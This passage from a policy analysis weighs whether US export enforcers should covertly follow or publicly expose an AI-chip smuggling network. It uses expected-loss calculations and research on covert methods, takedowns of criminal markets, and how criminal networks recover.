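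Real warning signs are less reliable. Suppose agents see 80% of discoveries coming, but also raise a false alarm in 20% of the investigations that would have succeeded. Each false alarm loses 1,675 servers, because BIS gives up an investigation that would have succeeded. Switching then saves only about 114 servers on average. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, BIS would do slightly better to ignore the signs and keep investigating.

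### Protecting a secret method for later cases

Before BIS uses a secret method, it should consider that the method can also be useful in later cases. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies when a country should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that using it may reveal it. The paper compares this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy.

In their model, the owner of the method sees how much is at stake each year and uses the method only if the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Let *u* be the chance that they do, and *G* the average gain when they do. The method survives to the next year with probability *S* if the owner uses it and *P* if not. A gain next year is worth *w* times as much as the same gain now. The value of the method, *V*, is then

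*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a game in which the roll of a fair die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6. They set *w* at 0.9 and assume that using the method halves its chance of surviving. If an unused method has a 10% chance of lasting another year, the owner should use it whatever the stakes. If an unused method is certain to last, the owner should wait for a roll of at least 4. Waiting is even more attractive when a few rare events have far higher stakes than the rest.

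Ordinary trackers are probably close to the first case, since some Chinese resellers already search servers for them. BIS gains little by saving them for later. A new detection method that smugglers don't suspect may be worth saving for a large shipment, particularly if one seizure would reveal it.

Using a method too often can expose it even if no single use does. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models an opponent who becomes more suspicious over time and breaks off contact permanently once her suspicion passes a threshold. If BIS stopped every shipment that an informant reported, the smugglers would soon start looking for the informant. BIS might have to let some small shipments through to stop a large one later.

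### Changing two assumptions

The ranking of the three responses depends heavily on how much of the trade returns after disclosure. If it resumes at a fraction *r* of its old volume, disclosure loses 5,000*r* servers, which is fewer than the 2,362.5 lost by following when *r* is below about 47%. If BIS can switch after one month, immediate disclosure is the best option only when *r* is below 30%, because a lower *r* also improves BIS's fallback.

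The length of the investigation matters too. If agents follow the shipments for *m* months and the chance of success stays at 70%, the expected loss is 1,950 + 137.5*m*. Following the shipments is still better than disclosure if it takes seven months (a loss of 2,912.5), but worse if it takes eight (3,050). Real investigations can easily take longer than eight months, as the Super Micro one did.

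Extending the investigation from three months to four would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success from 70% to at least about 75%. Investigators asking for more time should therefore be able to explain what they expect to learn in the extra month.

Officials should also change the assumptions together, because testing them one at a time would make following look safer than it is. Following for three months is still better if the trade resumes at 50% after disclosure, and following for five months is still better if it resumes at 60%. But if the trade resumes at 50% and following lasts five months, disclosure loses 2,500 servers and following loses 2,637.5.

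### How quickly criminal networks recover

The example assumes that smugglers adapt after BIS acts. Some older mathematical models treat the damage to a network as permanent. *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking* (2020) argues that a model is useful for advising police only if it includes the network's efforts to rebuild.

Some of the best measurements of recovery come from "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other sites offline with floods of traffic. The FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the domains of the 48 largest services in December 2022 and 13 more domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using records of millions of attacks and of visits to the seized sites.

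The first seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Just over half of the services came back, typically within a day. All of the sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days, and that wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) had also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI took down 15 booter sites in December 2018.

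The seizures hurt individual businesses. Of the 48 services in the first wave, 23 never returned, and the rest lost 80–90% of their visitors. But competitors and new entrants kept the market going. The effect on attacks may also be smaller than it looks, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

If disclosing a chip network had the same effect as the first wave at its strongest, a 40% reduction for six weeks, it would save only about 150 of the 6,000 servers. The real effect would probably be larger, because a front company needs a plausible data centre and a supplier's approval, while a booter can register a new web address in minutes. But the second wave had a weak effect, so each new listing may achieve less than the last.

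The effects of mass arrests may also be short-lived. In 2020, French, British and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) notes that the Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam only months later, and that British drug markets soon recovered. But large seizures are ambiguous evidence, because they can also mean that the police have become better at finding drugs.

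### When to watch and when to act

Police can sometimes stop a network's shipments while continuing to watch it. In a two-year investigation of drug importers in Montreal, they seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) used intercepted communications to reconstruct how the network responded. It became less centralised, and different people became important. Such flexibility usually helps a network survive, but Morselli and Petit suggest that under such intense surveillance it may have contributed to this network's downfall.

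BIS could try something similar in the example. If it secretly seized half of the servers during the three months of following, it would lose 375 fewer. The seizures would also make the smugglers more suspicious, but this would still be better than letting everything through as long as the chance of success, originally 70%, did not fall below 58%.

In 2017, police planned an operation against two online drug markets that began in secret and ended with a public announcement. The FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest such market at the time, without disclosing its role. Many users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, then closed it and announced what they had done.

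van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, tracked the 220 sellers who joined a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. Of these, 131 had a traceable history on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, but only about 2% came from Hansa alone. After Hansa closed, the number of sellers with no traceable history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many were established sellers who had abandoned their old names and customer reviews for fear that the police had identified them.

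That would hurt the sellers, since buyers on these markets rely on reviews. But some of the sellers may really have been new. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer people would have moved from it in any case. The study covers only the first weeks after the closure, so it cannot show a lasting fall in drug sales.

Watching also meant letting transactions continue. The police monitored about 1,000 a day while they ran Hansa, or around 27,000 in total, and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to Europol figures in IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018).

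Simulations can test more strategies than police could try in practice. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (Marshak, Rombach and colleagues, 2015) models a gang that begins with 40 members and keeps recruiting. Police start with a low-level member and follow links from person to person without knowing the gang's structure. At each step they can make an arrest, which also removes everyone below that person, or keep investigating to try to reach the leader. They may also reach a dead end and arrest nobody.

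Across 10,000 simulations of each strategy, longer investigations worked best against fast-growing gangs. Moderately long ones worked better against slow-growing gangs because fewer ended in dead ends. The police had the best chance of catching the leader if they started while the gang was small. However, the model favours long investigations because it assumes they take no more time than short ones, whereas BIS loses more chips each month it waits.

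Early action also worked best in an earlier study of a Dutch drug network, which Marshak and colleagues summarise. The study found that repeated disruption and reorganisation eventually made the network more robust.

Van Elteren and colleagues used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to simulate how criminal networks respond to arrests, the recruitment of informants and programmes to help people leave crime. Many of the simulated networks recovered. Arrests worked best against people who connected otherwise separate parts of a network, but even those effects faded. Some interventions left a network with more criminal activity but fewer visible connections, which would make it harder to investigate.

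In the simulation, recruiting informants worked best when the police chose them at random. That finding is of limited use to BIS, which would recruit informants mainly for information. The simulated informants only stop committing crimes and give the police no information.

The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) recommends continuing, adaptive interventions over single large operations. The invented network shows why this could help. Suppose BIS takes four months to find and list each new set of front companies, and each listing stops the trade for another four months. The network would deliver 150 servers a month for only 12 of the 24 months, a total of 1,800. That is better than any of the earlier results, including following with the freedom to switch. But it assumes that the third listing works as well as the first, and the booter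 seizures give some reason to doubt that.

A small agency may also need different targets from a large one. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market, using data on 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked on a large scale. When the police could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more sales by removing many minor users or flooding the market with unreliable signals. Chip smuggling probably has far fewer participants and relies on a few brokers whom suppliers trust, so targeting the most important participants may work better there.

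All these models depend on reasonably accurate data about who works with whom. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) warns that police data on criminal networks are often flawed, and that investigators can overlook or lose intelligence through corruption or poor judgement. An agency that knows about only three of ten brokers may arrest the wrong one.

### What the count leaves out

The calculation counts every server equally, but a military laboratory and an online retailer would use them very differently. It also ignores that chips are most valuable when new. Following loses 750 servers in the first three months, while disclosure loses none in that period. The two options would be equal if those early servers mattered about 1.85 times as much as later ones, perhaps because they were going to a missile designer.

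BIS may never find out where the servers went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the data centres housing only about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

The count also leaves out other smugglers. Suppose ten more networks of the same size would together move 60,000 servers in 24 months. Following beats disclosure by 637.5 servers in the original example, so disclosure would be the better choice if early publicity reduced the other networks' trade by just over 1%. Nobody knows whether it would. The arrests after a successful covert investigation would also deter people, and a public listing could teach other smugglers what to avoid.

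A conviction has some value beyond the servers it keeps from being diverted, and waiting may be the only way to get one. *Feds weigh public risk, evidence in terror probes* (Bluestein, 2009) describes FBI agents in Atlanta in 2006 who watched a suspected terrorist leave a shop with materials that could be used to make a bomb. If they had stopped him then, their case might have been too weak for a conviction. Chip investigators also have to choose between acting early and waiting for stronger evidence, though with less immediate danger.

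If exposure could send a source in China to prison for life, officials should decide whether that risk is acceptable before they do any calculations. They should not convert the danger into an equivalent number of servers, or reverse their decision because the expected loss is low.

Either main option can be unfair. Disclosure may ruin an honest reseller if BIS has misread the evidence, and the example assumes that BIS has identified the right companies. Following can be unfair to a supplier. If BIS watched a supplier sell to the network for three months without warning it, the supplier could reasonably object to a fine for those sales.

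Diplomatic damage may appear only in later cases. If Malaysian officials learned that American agents had let smuggled servers cross the country without telling them, Malaysian police might be less willing to help next time. A surprise announcement that embarrassed the government could have a similar effect. BIS would then have to assume a lower chance of success for any plan that relied on Malaysian help.
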